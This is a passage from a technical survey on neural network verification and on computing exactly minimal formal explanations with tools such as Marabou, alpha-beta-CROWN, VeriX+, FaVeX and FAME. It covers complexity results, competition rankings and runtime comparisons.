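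The version of the example with 784 features like x₂ shows how the deletion loop can run into the worst case. The true margin is always 0.4, and at ε = 0.05 each free feature lowers the best relaxed bound by 0.025 until the solver splits on it. A search that closes a branch only when this bound is positive can leave at most 15 free features unsplit, so the loop's first 15 queries need no splits. The 45th query needs 30 splits on every branch, or about a billion branches, and the 784th needs 2⁷⁶⁹. A complete verifier of this kind would eventually free every feature, but no computer could finish the run. Relaxing each pair of ReLUs jointly would avoid all these splits, so a better relaxation can help an exact verifier more than a faster processor can.

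Katz and colleagues proved that deciding queries about ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a counterexample can be checked quickly. To prove that it is also NP-hard, they showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. No known polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary 3-SAT formula is satisfiable.

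Their construction needs only small changes to produce a query of the kind that explanations use. Let each variable xⱼ of the formula be an input with original value 0.5 and radius 0.5, so that it ranges from 0 to 1. Write the negation of xⱼ as 1 − xⱼ, and let the margin be

m = Σᵢ ReLU(1 − sᵢ) + Σⱼ (xⱼ − ReLU(2xⱼ − 1)),

where sᵢ is the sum of the three literals in clause i. Each term in the second sum is the distance from xⱼ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, the first sum is zero only if every clause has a true literal. Neither sum is ever negative, so the margin reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could decide this query quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

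The second sum replaces a step in Katz and colleagues' proof that doesn't work as printed. They tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ, for a small δ. But both terms are 0 at x = 0.5, so the condition allows a value it was meant to exclude. The theorem still holds with the replacement.

NP-completeness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm decides every query in time polynomial in the size of the network. Typical queries may still be easy, and a query whose ReLUs are all stable can be decided by solving a single linear program.

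### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, splits on ReLUs as Marabou does but uses linear bounds to close branches. It first computes an α-CROWN bound for the query. If the bound isn't positive, it splits an unstable ReLU, bounds both halves, discards any half with a positive bound and continues with the rest. This procedure is called branch and bound. The "β" refers to a method that includes each branch's condition, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, in the bound computation, so that the branch doesn't need a linear program. Graphics processors can compute these bounds efficiently. The verifier also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

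On the x₂ query, the first bound is −0.1 because no single slope for the second ReLU's lower line suits both halves of the range. Splitting on the first ReLU allows each half to have its own slope. If the first ReLU is on, the x₂ terms cancel and a slope of 0 gives a bound of 0.4. If it is off, a slope of 1 gives 0.4 + x₂ − x₂ = 0.4.

### Marabou in the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers every year on shared problems, each with a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. Marabou came second in 2023 and was the best verifier that ran without a graphics processor. It came third of eight in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues' report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

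Marabou is not among the tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, so it has no current ranking. α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2024 to 2026. The table shows selected results from the 2026 main track, which had 3,373 problems and 13 tools.

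| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

NeuralSAT's method is the closest to Marabou's because it also builds on SMT solving, but NeuralSAT uses a graphics processor. Vibecheck is a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came within 3% of the winner's score.

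SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it never splits. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the problem undecided if none of them settles it. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that difference comes from weaker hardware and from benchmarks on which it has no results, so the 27% does not reflect only the limits of relaxations. Still, the shortfall is mainly in proofs, which the deletion loop needs to free features.

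α,β-CROWN, the best exact verifier, also leaves some queries undecided. One of the 2026 benchmarks draws on 60,000 robustness checks of image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 checks (5%), and on 14% of the checks for the worst network. Ladner and colleagues include the benchmark designer's warning that complete verification is becoming "a major computational bottleneck" for such networks.

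### Rounding errors

The theorems about complete verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the programs mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Katz and colleagues chose floating point because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and recomputed its tables if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They wrote that this increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness".

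In the deletion loop, a false SAT is easy to catch by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false UNSAT is more serious, because the resulting explanation may not be sufficient. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's competition version could report that no counterexample existed on problems that should have had one. Brix and colleagues trace this to Gurobi, which could wrongly return "Infeasible". The networks were vision transformers, which use operations that the plain ReLU networks in explanation experiments don't have, so the error is little direct evidence about those experiments.

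Even the result of checking a counterexample can depend on the computer. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two rankings for 2025, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the permitted region but accept an output that falls short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns full points, but the organizers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference program also rounds, so these rules make borderline results reproducible but don't settle which answer is mathematically right.

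An exactly minimal explanation is therefore exact only up to rounding error, and the result is least certain for queries whose smallest margin is close to zero.

### Checkable proofs of UNSAT

Marabou can record a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check. The proof is a tree with the same splits as the search. Each leaf has a list of multipliers that combine the branch's linear equations into a single equation that the variables' bounds make impossible. In the example's branch x₂ ≥ 0, substituting a₁ = x₂ into the equation for the margin gives m = 0.4 + a₂, which can't hold because a₂ = 0 and m ≤ 0 in this branch. The checker repeats such sums and checks a similar argument for each bound that the solver derived from a ReLU.

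Wu, Isac and colleagues report that Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems, with "only mild overhead" for generating and checking them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. A larger drawback than the overhead is that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features and not with its parallel mode. The ACAS Xu networks also have only 300 ReLUs each, and a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential.

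Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to shorten the proofs by verifying a smaller network. Their method merges units whose outputs have similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to cover the resulting error. For example, if a unit's output lies between 0.09 and 0.11 and feeds the next layer with a weight of −5, the method can delete the unit and add the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the next layer. The complete proof has two parts, one showing that the small network has no counterexample and the other that its outputs include all those of the original network.

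The program first verifies the small network without recording a proof. If it finds a counterexample that fails on the original network, it restores some detail and tries again. It generates the two proofs only after an UNSAT answer, which avoids generating proofs for abstractions that are too coarse. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and give no measurements, so how much shorter the proofs would be is unknown. The VNN-COMP organizers list mandatory proofs of UNSAT as a longer-term goal.

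A finished explanation needs only one of these proofs, for its final set of free features, and a counterexample for each remaining feature. A program could therefore run the whole deletion loop in Marabou's fastest mode, then repeat only the last successful query with proof production turned on. However, that query has the most free features and may be among the hardest.

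## What an exactly minimal explanation costs

The time needed to compute an exactly minimal explanation is roughly the product of three numbers:

queries × checks per query × time per check.

Marabou runs one check per rival class, so a ten-class network needs up to nine checks per query. With 784 queries for an MNIST image, the deletion loop may have to run Marabou 7,056 times.

VeriX uses this loop unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that it took an average of 175 seconds per MNIST digit and 854 seconds per traffic sign. The heuristic tool Anchors took 13 and 26 seconds but gave no guarantee. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, VeriX+, which usually makes fewer queries and runs fewer checks per query. The time per check still depends on Marabou.

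### Testing features in groups

VeriX+ can free many features with one query. Its binary search takes a list of features in traversal order and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the list in half and test whether the first half can vary together with everything freed so far.
2. If the verifier proves it, free the whole first half and test the second half as a group. Free that too if the proof succeeds, and otherwise search it from step 1.
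3. If the first half fails, search it from step 1, and then do the same with the second half.
4. If a single feature fails its query, keep it fixed.

With an exact verifier, this search returns the same explanation as the one-by-one loop. If a group of features can vary together, the loop would have freed each of them in turn, because every superset of a sufficient explanation is sufficient. If they cannot, the search works down to single features in the original order.

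The search needs only two queries if every feature can be freed. If none can, all the group queries are wasted. Let q(n) be the number of queries for n features in this worst case. Then

q(2n) = 2q(n) + 1 and q(2n + 1) = q(n + 1) + q(n) + 1, with q(2) = 2 and q(3) = 4.

This gives 1.5 queries per feature for an image of 1,024 pixels and 1.65 for one of 784.

VeriX+ also offers a version of QuickXplain. If the first half of a list fails, this version tests the second half before splitting either half. If the second half passes, the program frees all of it and searches only the first half. If both fail, it searches them one after the other. For m features, this version makes ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 queries in the best case and 2(m − 1) in the worst.

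| Method | 784 pixels, best case | 784 pixels, worst case | 1,024 pixels, best case | 1,024 pixels, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 784 | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Binary search | 2 | 1,295 | 2 | 1,535 |
| QuickXplain | 10 | 1,566 | 11 | 2,046 |

QuickXplain can free later features before earlier ones, so its explanation may differ from those of the other two methods and is often slightly smaller.

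In practice, the number of queries depends on the size of the explanation. On six image networks, the QuickXplain version averaged between 211 and 985 queries per image, or 2.0 to 2.6 per pixel in the explanation. It made 24% to 33% fewer queries than Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier adaptation of QuickXplain because it doesn't retest a single feature that has just failed. Dichotomic search, another earlier method, starts over each time it finds a feature that must stay fixed. It averaged up to 5,219 queries per image, about five times as many as the one-by-one loop would need.

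### Checking the likeliest rival first

A query succeeds only if the predicted class scores higher than all nine other classes, so a successful query always takes nine checks. A failed query can stop at the first class that might score higher than the predicted one. VeriX checked the other classes in no particular order, whereas VeriX+ starts with the class with the second-highest score, since a small change is most likely to flip the decision to that class.

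This ranking can save checks only on failed queries. On the fully connected MNIST network, VeriX's one-by-one loop kept an average of 186.7 pixels, each because its query failed. The other 597 queries succeeded and took nine checks each, so a perfect ranking could avoid at most 21% of the checks. The measured time fell by 12%, from 92.3 to 81.4 seconds. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, more than half of the queries failed, so a perfect ranking could avoid up to 49% of the checks. The measured time fell by 31%.

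Group queries complement the ranking because they replace successful queries, which are the ones that need all nine checks.

### Why the traversal order changes the size

Freeing a few influential pixels early can force the loop to keep many weak ones, so a good order starts with the pixels that matter least.

VeriX changes one pixel at a time and runs the network to measure how much the predicted class's score drops. For MNIST it replaces a brightness b with 1 − b, and for traffic signs it sets the pixel to zero. It then visits the pixels from the smallest drop to the largest. On MNIST, this order gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, compared with 294.2 for random orders. On traffic signs, with a radius of 0.5%, the averages were 357.0 pixels for this order and 383.5 for random orders.

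Turning a black pixel white is a much larger change than an explanation with a radius of 5% permits. VeriX+ therefore varies one pixel at a time within the radius and uses interval bounds or CROWN to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It visits the pixels with the highest bounds first. Loose bounds can make the order worse and the explanation longer, but the explanation is still sufficient and has no removable features, because the exact verifier decides each query.

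De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban argue that the bound should be on the margin instead. A pixel that lowers the predicted class's score does little harm if it also lowers the rivals' scores. Their program FaVeX orders pixels this way, using either interval bounds or α-CROWN. They compared the orders on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 ReLUs each. The table shows the average explanation size in pixels over 100 images.

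| Traversal order | MNIST, 2×10 | GTSRB, 2×10 | MNIST, 2×50 | GTSRB, 2×50 | CIFAR-10, 2×50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 91.26 | 737.02 | 94.02 | 851.64 | 310.56 |
| VeriX+, bound on the score | 72.08 | 357.26 | 77.46 | 289.56 | 222.66 |
| FaVeX, margin with intervals | 70.90 | 355.52 | 82.74 | 287.25 | 220.96 |
| FaVeX, margin with α-CROWN | 79.85 | 352.26 | 102.35 | 287.02 | 204.23 |

All four rows use the same search and verifier. Apart from any timeouts, every explanation is exactly minimal, yet on the larger GTSRB network the VeriX order gives explanations three times as long as the others.

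Tighter bounds also don't guarantee a better pixel order. On MNIST, α-CROWN produced longer explanations than simple intervals, and on the larger MNIST network it did worse than the VeriX order. All of these methods rank pixels by their individual effects, although the length of an explanation depends on their combined effect.

### VeriX+ with Marabou

Wu, Li and colleagues tested VeriX+ on the first 100 test images of each dataset, excluding images whose classification is robust when every pixel is free. The radius was 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB and CIFAR-10. They used a workstation with AMD Ryzen 7 5700G processors and 32 GB of memory. The table gives average sizes in pixels, or in tokens (words or pieces of words) for IMDB, followed by the time per input in parentheses. Both VeriX+ columns use the bound-based order.

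| Network | VeriX | VeriX+, binary search | VeriX+, QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 186.7 (92.3 s) | 179.5 (28.4 s) | 179.0 (32.2 s) |
| MNIST-CNN | 105.7 (439.2 s) | 100.8 (42.0 s) | 100.6 (47.4 s) |
| GTSRB-FC | 529.4 (614.9 s) | 333.6 (149.7 s) | 333.4 (196.1 s) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 569.0 (1,897.6 s) | 355.8 (251.0 s) | 355.3 (330.1 s) |
| CIFAR10-FC | 588.9 (438.0 s) | 465.8 (238.8 s) | 465.7 (316.9 s) |
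| CIFAR10-CNN | 664.8 (1,617.0 s) | 553.5 (371.1 s) | 552.8 (482.2 s) |
| TaxiNet transformer | 150.2 (749.2 s) | 91.2 (377.5 s) | 91.0 (404.6 s) |
| IMDB transformer | 20.0 (161.2 s) | 15.0 (37.3 s) | 15.0 (42.3 s) |

On GTSRB-CNN, ranking the rivals cut the time from 1,897.6 to 1,312.7 seconds. Binary search then cut it to 394.0 seconds, and the new traversal order cut it to 251.0. The new order also shortened the explanation by 37%, which saved time because a shorter explanation takes fewer queries to find.

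QuickXplain barely shortens explanations when the order is already good. It shortened the GTSRB-FC explanations from 529.4 to 485.0 pixels with the VeriX order, but by only 0.2 pixels on average with the bound-based order, where it also took 31% longer than binary search.

The last two rows of the table cover transformers, the type of network behind language models. TaxiNet uses pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre of a taxiway. The IMDB network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Wu, Li and colleagues calculated the average of 15 tokens per review only from reviews that were longer than 500 tokens and had explanations of fewer than 50 tokens. The guarantee of exact minimality is also less certain for transformers, because they normally contain softmax operations. These are not piecewise linear, so splitting cases as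 a verifier does for ReLUs may not lead to an exact answer.

A separate comparison with other formal methods includes query counts, so the time per query can be estimated. Its average sizes differ from those above, so it probably covers different images. These runs used the QuickXplain version.

| Network | Pixels in the explanation | Queries | Time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 167.8 | 437.0 | 35.6 s | 0.08 s |
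| MNIST-CNN | 82.4 | 211.0 | 34.6 s | 0.16 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 251.6 | 511.2 | 140.0 s | 0.27 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 275.1 | 559.3 | 251.0 s | 0.45 s |
| CIFAR10-FC | 378.9 | 764.7 | 251.9 s | 0.33 s |
| CIFAR10-CNN | 488.6 | 984.9 | 478.9 s | 0.49 s |

An exact query therefore took less than half a second on average, even though it could involve nine runs of Marabou.

The computation needed also varies with the image. On MNIST-FC, the average explanation had 177.2 pixels for correctly classified digits and 398.9 for misclassified ones, so mistakes probably take more queries to explain. Training the same network on adversarial examples shortened the average explanation for correctly classified digits to 128.2 pixels. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest treating long explanations as a warning. When they gave MNIST-CNN a mix of digits and traffic signs, a randomly chosen sign had a longer explanation than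 a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time.

### How small these networks are

The queries are fast because the networks are tiny. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the VeriX+ paper, lists the layers of all six image networks. Each network has 20 ReLUs, in two layers of ten if it is fully connected and in a single layer if it is convolutional.

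Each convolutional network computes the same kind of function as a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. The paper lists no activation function for the two convolutional layers, so they are affine, and together with the next affine layer they amount to one matrix multiplication and one added vector.

With 20 ReLUs, a search considers at most 2²⁰ (about a million) on/off combinations for each rival. That many is manageable, and bound tightening usually leaves far fewer. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban put the practical range for exactly minimal explanations at 20 to 60 ReLUs. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, which has several thousand.

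The time per check depends on the type of network and rises quickly with its size. In the original VeriX experiments with a radius of 3%, a check on a fully connected MNIST network took 0.013 seconds on average, and a full explanation took 161 seconds. On a convolutional network, a check took 0.484 seconds and an explanation took 4,957 seconds (83 minutes). For traffic signs, the convolutional network needed 3.6 hours per explanation. Better search can reduce the number of queries by a modest factor, but it can't make up for checks that become exponentially harder. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet scale to large modern models.

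### Timeouts count as failures

When Marabou returns "unknown", for example because a check times out, VeriX+ treats the query as failed. It then splits the group of features and continues searching or, if the query concerned a single feature, keeps that feature fixed even though Marabou found no counterexample. A run with timeouts therefore guarantees minimality only relative to Marabou and its time limit.

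If VeriX+ used the same limit of 300 seconds per check as VeriX, the average times imply that timeouts must have been rare on the six image networks. With binary search, GTSRB-CNN took an average of 251 seconds per image, which allows an average of at most 0.84 timeouts per image. The maximum is about 1.2 for CIFAR10-CNN and less than 0.1 for MNIST-FC. The verifier therefore found a real counterexample for nearly every pixel in these explanations.

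Timeouts can also make binary search and the one-by-one loop return different explanations for the same traversal order. In De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's experiments on the larger GTSRB network, the average explanation size ranged from 286.99 to 287.02 pixels across search methods, probably because a few queries timed out in some runs but not in others.

### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries often differ by one feature, but VeriX+ starts each one from scratch. FaVeX saves time in three ways:

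- **Reusing branches.** When the verifier finishes a query, FaVeX saves the final branches of its search, each of which is a list of ReLUs assumed to be on or off. The next query starts from those branches instead of from an undivided problem.
- **A restricted attack.** FaVeX takes the input that came closest to changing the decision in the previous query. It holds the earlier features at that input's values and varies only the new ones, running 128 short gradient searches in parallel.
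- **Falling back to single features.** FaVeX begins with binary search but switches to testing features one by one after the first single-feature query fails. By then, further large groups of removable features are unlikely, and testing groups mostly wastes queries.

All of these changes preserve soundness. The saved branches cover every on/off possibility for the ReLUs they split on, so they still cover all inputs when the permitted region grows. The verifier must compute new bounds for each branch, but it doesn't have to repeat the splits that produced it. The attack can only produce counterexamples, and the program confirms each one by running the network.

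De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban measured the effect of each step on the same small networks. All the methods in the table use the OVAL verifier on a graphics processor and the same traversal order for each dataset. The table shows average seconds per image, and each column to the right of binary search adds one technique.

| Network and radius | One by one | Binary search | + branch reuse | + restricted attack | + fallback (FaVeX) |
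|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×10, 0.1 | 182.62 | 65.21 | not used | 25.98 | 21.21 |
| GTSRB, 2×10, 0.05 | 518.34 | 345.48 | not used | 56.26 | 26.08 |
| MNIST, 2×50, 0.2 | 243.38 | 146.45 | not used | 58.33 | 48.16 |
| GTSRB, 2×50, 0.1 | 688.24 | 476.55 | 275.47 | 55.40 | 30.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×50, 2/255 | 468.23 | 197.55 | 110.91 | 25.13 | 13.92 |

FaVeX was 3 to 16 times faster than binary search with the same verifier. These speedups are not a comparison with Marabou, because the VeriX+ experiments used different hardware, radii and trained networks. In the three rows without branch reuse, OVAL passed hard queries directly to a mixed-integer solver, so it had no branches of its own to reuse.

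The restricted attack made the largest difference in most rows. On the larger GTSRB network, it cut the time by a factor of five. An explanation with 287 pixels requires at least 287 failed queries. A quick attack can settle many of these without an exact search, but it can't settle successful queries, which need a proof.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save a different kind of information in Marabou. When Marabou proves that a branch contains no counterexample, it records the branch's combination of ReLU states as a conflict. If a later query reaches the same combination, a satisfiability solver rejects that branch immediately. The satisfiability solver can also use conflicts to infer the states of other ReLUs. For example, if "unit 3 on and unit 7 off" is a conflict, then unit 7 must be on whenever unit 3 is.

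A conflict remains valid only if the new query permits no inputs that the old one excluded. After a group query fails, binary search tests part of the group, which shrinks the permitted region, so the program can reuse the conflicts. After a query succeeds, the search frees other features, and the new region includes inputs that the old query excluded, so the program can't reuse the conflicts. It can reuse FaVeX's branches in both cases, because it keeps only how they divide the problem and proves each part again.

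Elsaleh and colleagues report that reusing conflicts gave speed-ups of up to 1.9 times when verifying a controller for docking spacecraft, and 1.35 times when finding the largest safe radius around an image. For explanations, they measured the size reached within a time budget, and reuse made almost no difference, with an average of 848.52 pixels without it and 844.21 with it. These averages cover only the 70 of 1,000 traffic signs that produced conflicts to reuse. For those 70, the solver recorded 92 conflicts per image but used them only 2.3 times. The explanations are long because the free pixels could take any value, rather than only values within a small radius.

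### Why programs don't look for the minimum

All these methods stop once they find an exactly minimal explanation. Finding a minimum one, with the fewest possible features, is a harder kind of problem and would remain so even with a faster verifier.

To decide whether an explanation with at most k features exists, a program must determine whether there is a set of at most k features such that, for every permitted change to the other features, the decision holds. For fully connected networks, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems with this "there is … for every" structure. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) gives the same result for ReLU networks and explanations that must withstand every permitted change.

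Even if an exact verifier answered every query instantly, a program probably could not always find a minimum explanation with a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. If it could, the complexity classes above NP would collapse into a much smaller family, which most researchers consider unlikely.

Much of the difficulty comes from choosing which features to fix. If each free feature can switch to only one alternative value, a single run of the network checks whether a set is sufficient, but finding a smallest sufficient set is still NP-complete. The problem is easy for a perceptron, a linear classifier, because an algorithm can rank the features by importance and fix them in that order until the free ones can't change the decision.

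Even an approximately minimum explanation may be hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers explanations that must preserve the decision with a chosen probability over a dataset. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any fixed bound of the smallest one. This result doesn't settle the question for explanations with a radius, which define sufficiency differently. But the deletion loop offers no such guarantee for those explanations, since an exactly minimal one can include 783 pixels when one pixel would suffice.

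Programs therefore rely on good traversal orders, and it is hard to know how close they come to the minimum. Wu and colleagues tried 100 random orders on each of ten MNIST images, and the VeriX order almost always gave a smaller explanation than the random ones. The bound-based order later shortened MNIST explanations by only about 4% to 5%, which led Wu, Li and colleagues to speculate that the originals were already close to the minimum. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's results suggest that this isn't true of every MNIST network. On their smallest one, changing the order cut the average explanation from 91.26 to 70.90 pixels, so the VeriX explanations were on average at least 29% larger than the minimum.

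## Measuring the gap and closing it with exact checks

Running a relaxation first leaves fewer features for an exact verifier to check. FAME's second phase starts with an explanation that is minimal relative to CROWN and uses exact queries only for the features whose status is still unknown. The number of features the exact verifier removes measures the minimality gap.

Let A be the free set that CROWN has certified, and let S be the set of features still fixed. For each feature j in S, CROWN failed to certify A ∪ {j}, either because a counterexample exists or because the bound was too loose. The second phase searches for counterexamples with a fast attack and runs Marabou only on the cases where the attack finds none.

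### Fixing features with attacks

Boumazouza and colleagues attack each feature j in S separately, letting only j and the features in A vary, and then fix in a single step every feature whose attack succeeds. This is safe because a successful attack on j finds a counterexample that changes only j and features in A. No later step can free j, because every later free set contains A and adding j would permit the same counterexample. The attacks can run in parallel, whereas features must be freed either in some order or with a joint certificate.

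The proof requires j to be among the features that vary. The paper's pseudocode passes every feature except j to the attack, and in its procedure for freeing single features, the argument in that position is the set of features that may vary. If it means the same here, the counterexample would leave j unchanged and would not prove that j must be fixed. The program could then fix features that Marabou would have freed, and the measured gap would be too small. This is probably only a slip in the notation, because the text next to the pseudocode describes relaxing a specific feature and looking for a counterexample.

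The experiments use the fast gradient sign attack, which computes one gradient at the original input, moves every free feature by the full radius in the direction that works against the predicted class, and runs the network on the result. In the two-input example at ε = 1, CROWN keeps both features. The attack on x₁ moves it to −1, where the margin is −0.1, so x₁ stays fixed. The attack on x₂ fails because the margin is 0.4 whatever the value of x₂. Marabou then proves that x₂ can be free, and the explanation shrinks to {x₁}.

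A single large step can also miss a counterexample. Suppose the margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.1, with x originally at 0 and a radius of 1. The margin falls as x increases from 0, so the attack jumps to x = 1, where the margin is 0.4 again. It skips x = 0.5, where the margin is −0.1. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, would have found the counterexample. FAME's code includes projected gradient descent as an option.

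The attacks come after the first phase because a larger free set gives them more features to change, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

### What Marabou removes

The program then runs VeriX+'s binary search on the features that the attacks left undecided, using Marabou as the verifier. If Marabou settles every query, the explanation is exactly minimal. The table shows average feature counts, with the time per image on an Apple M2 Pro in parentheses.

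| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, relaxed bounds only | Undecided after attacks | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16 (13.87 s) | 225.14 (8.78 s) | 44.21 | 224.41 (13.72 s) |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 (56.72 s) | 122.09 (5.6 s) | 104.09 | 113.53 (33.75 s) |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 (56.18 s) | 332.74 (5.26 s) | 11.93 | 332.66 (9.26 s) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 (185.03 s) | 322.42 (7.42 s) | 219.57 | 322.42 (138.12 s) |

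The exact step removed very few features. The average explanation lost 0.73 features on MNIST-FC, 8.56 on MNIST-CNN, 0.08 on GTSRB-FC and none on GTSRB-CNN. Because the step removes whole features, it shortened at most about 8% of the GTSRB-FC explanations. Unless Marabou ran out of time on some queries, the rest were already exactly minimal, as were all the GTSRB-CNN explanations. If the limit was 300 seconds per check, as in VeriX, the average time implies fewer than one timeout for every two images.

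On GTSRB-CNN, the exact step increased the time from 7.42 to 138.12 seconds without freeing any features. Binary search is a poor choice here because, if none of 220 features can be freed, it makes 347 queries, while testing them one by one takes 220. FaVeX's fallback to single features would avoid most of the extra queries. Elsaleh and colleagues' method for reusing conflicts should also help, because so many group queries fail. But a better attack would probably save the most time, because nearly all of these features had a counterexample.

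### The upper bound and the measured reduction

A successful attack shows that a feature cannot be removed, so the number of undecided features is an upper bound on the minimality gap. This bound takes little computation and needs no exact verifier, but on these networks it was far above the number of features that Marabou removed.

The main reason is that attacks miss counterexamples. On GTSRB-CNN, this accounts for the whole difference, apart from any timeouts. Marabou freed none of the 219.57 undecided features, so each had a counterexample that the single gradient step hadn't found. The attacks settled 96% of features on GTSRB-FC, 80% on MNIST-FC, 32% on GTSRB-CNN and 15% on MNIST-CNN.

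The decision may also hold when either of two features is free but not when both are. Both attacks then fail, so the upper limit is two, but Marabou can free only one of the features. This may explain part of the difference on MNIST-CNN, where Marabou freed 8.56 of 104.09 undecided features.

The paper uses "distance to minimality" for both quantities. It defines the term as the number of features in the explanation that are missing from the closest exactly minimal one, but the average distances it reports, 44.21 for MNIST-FC and 104.09 for MNIST-CNN, count undecided features. The abstract's phrase "worst-case distance" is more accurate. A reader who took 104.09 for the actual gap would conclude that 85% of the average MNIST-CNN explanation was superfluous, whereas Marabou removed 7% of it.

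Marabou might also remove more features in another traversal order. On MNIST-CNN, the largest possible average reduction is therefore between 8.56 and 104.09. When Marabou proves that no single feature can be removed, the order makes no difference and the gap is zero.

These small gaps were measured on networks with only 20 ReLUs each, where CROWN has few chances to lose precision. Nobody has measured the gap on ResNet-2B, which was too large for Marabou. Attacks could have given an upper limit on that gap, because they only require running the network and computing gradients, but Boumazouza and colleagues don't report one.

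### Is FAME smaller and faster than VeriX+?

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME "consistently" produces smaller explanations than VeriX+ and is significantly faster, but their table supports this on only two of the four networks. The fairest comparison is between VeriX+ alone and FAME followed by VeriX+, because both aim for exactly minimal explanations.

On MNIST-CNN, the combined method's explanations are 29% smaller than those of VeriX+ alone and take 40% less time. On GTSRB-CNN, they are 5% smaller and take 25% less time. On MNIST-FC, they are 20% smaller, but the times are nearly equal (13.72 and 13.87 seconds). On GTSRB-FC, the combined method is six times as fast, but its explanations are larger, with 332.66 features against 313.42 for VeriX+ alone.

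These size differences all come from which features each method frees first, not from the strength of the verifier, since both methods finish with Marabou's exact checks. Once FAME has freed a set of features, Marabou can add to it but can't exchange it for a better one, so the exact step couldn't fix the long GTSRB-FC explanations. A single greedy round of FAME had left an average of only 243.18 features on that network, so starting Marabou from those explanations would have guaranteed an average no larger.

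FAME runs much faster without the exact step. It is then about 1.6 times as fast as VeriX+ on MNIST-FC, 10 times on MNIST-CNN, 11 times on GTSRB-FC and 25 times on GTSRB-CNN. Since Marabou removed so few features, skipping the exact step is the better choice on these networks for anyone who needs a short explanation but not a proof that it is exactly minimal.

### Why the two papers disagree about VeriX+

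The comparison also depends on how well the VeriX+ baseline performed. Wu, Li and colleagues reported much smaller MNIST explanations with VeriX+ than Boumazouza and colleagues did.

| Network | VeriX+ in the FAME paper | VeriX+ in its own paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16 | 179.5 | +56% |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 | 100.8 | +59% |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 | 333.6 | −6% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 | 355.8 | −5% |

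Most of the obvious reasons don't explain the difference. Both papers use the same trained networks and radii, leave out images whose classification is robust, run binary search with the bound-based order, and check the most likely rival class first. The 100 images may differ, but that alone is unlikely to raise the average by more than half on both MNIST networks while barely raising it on GTSRB.

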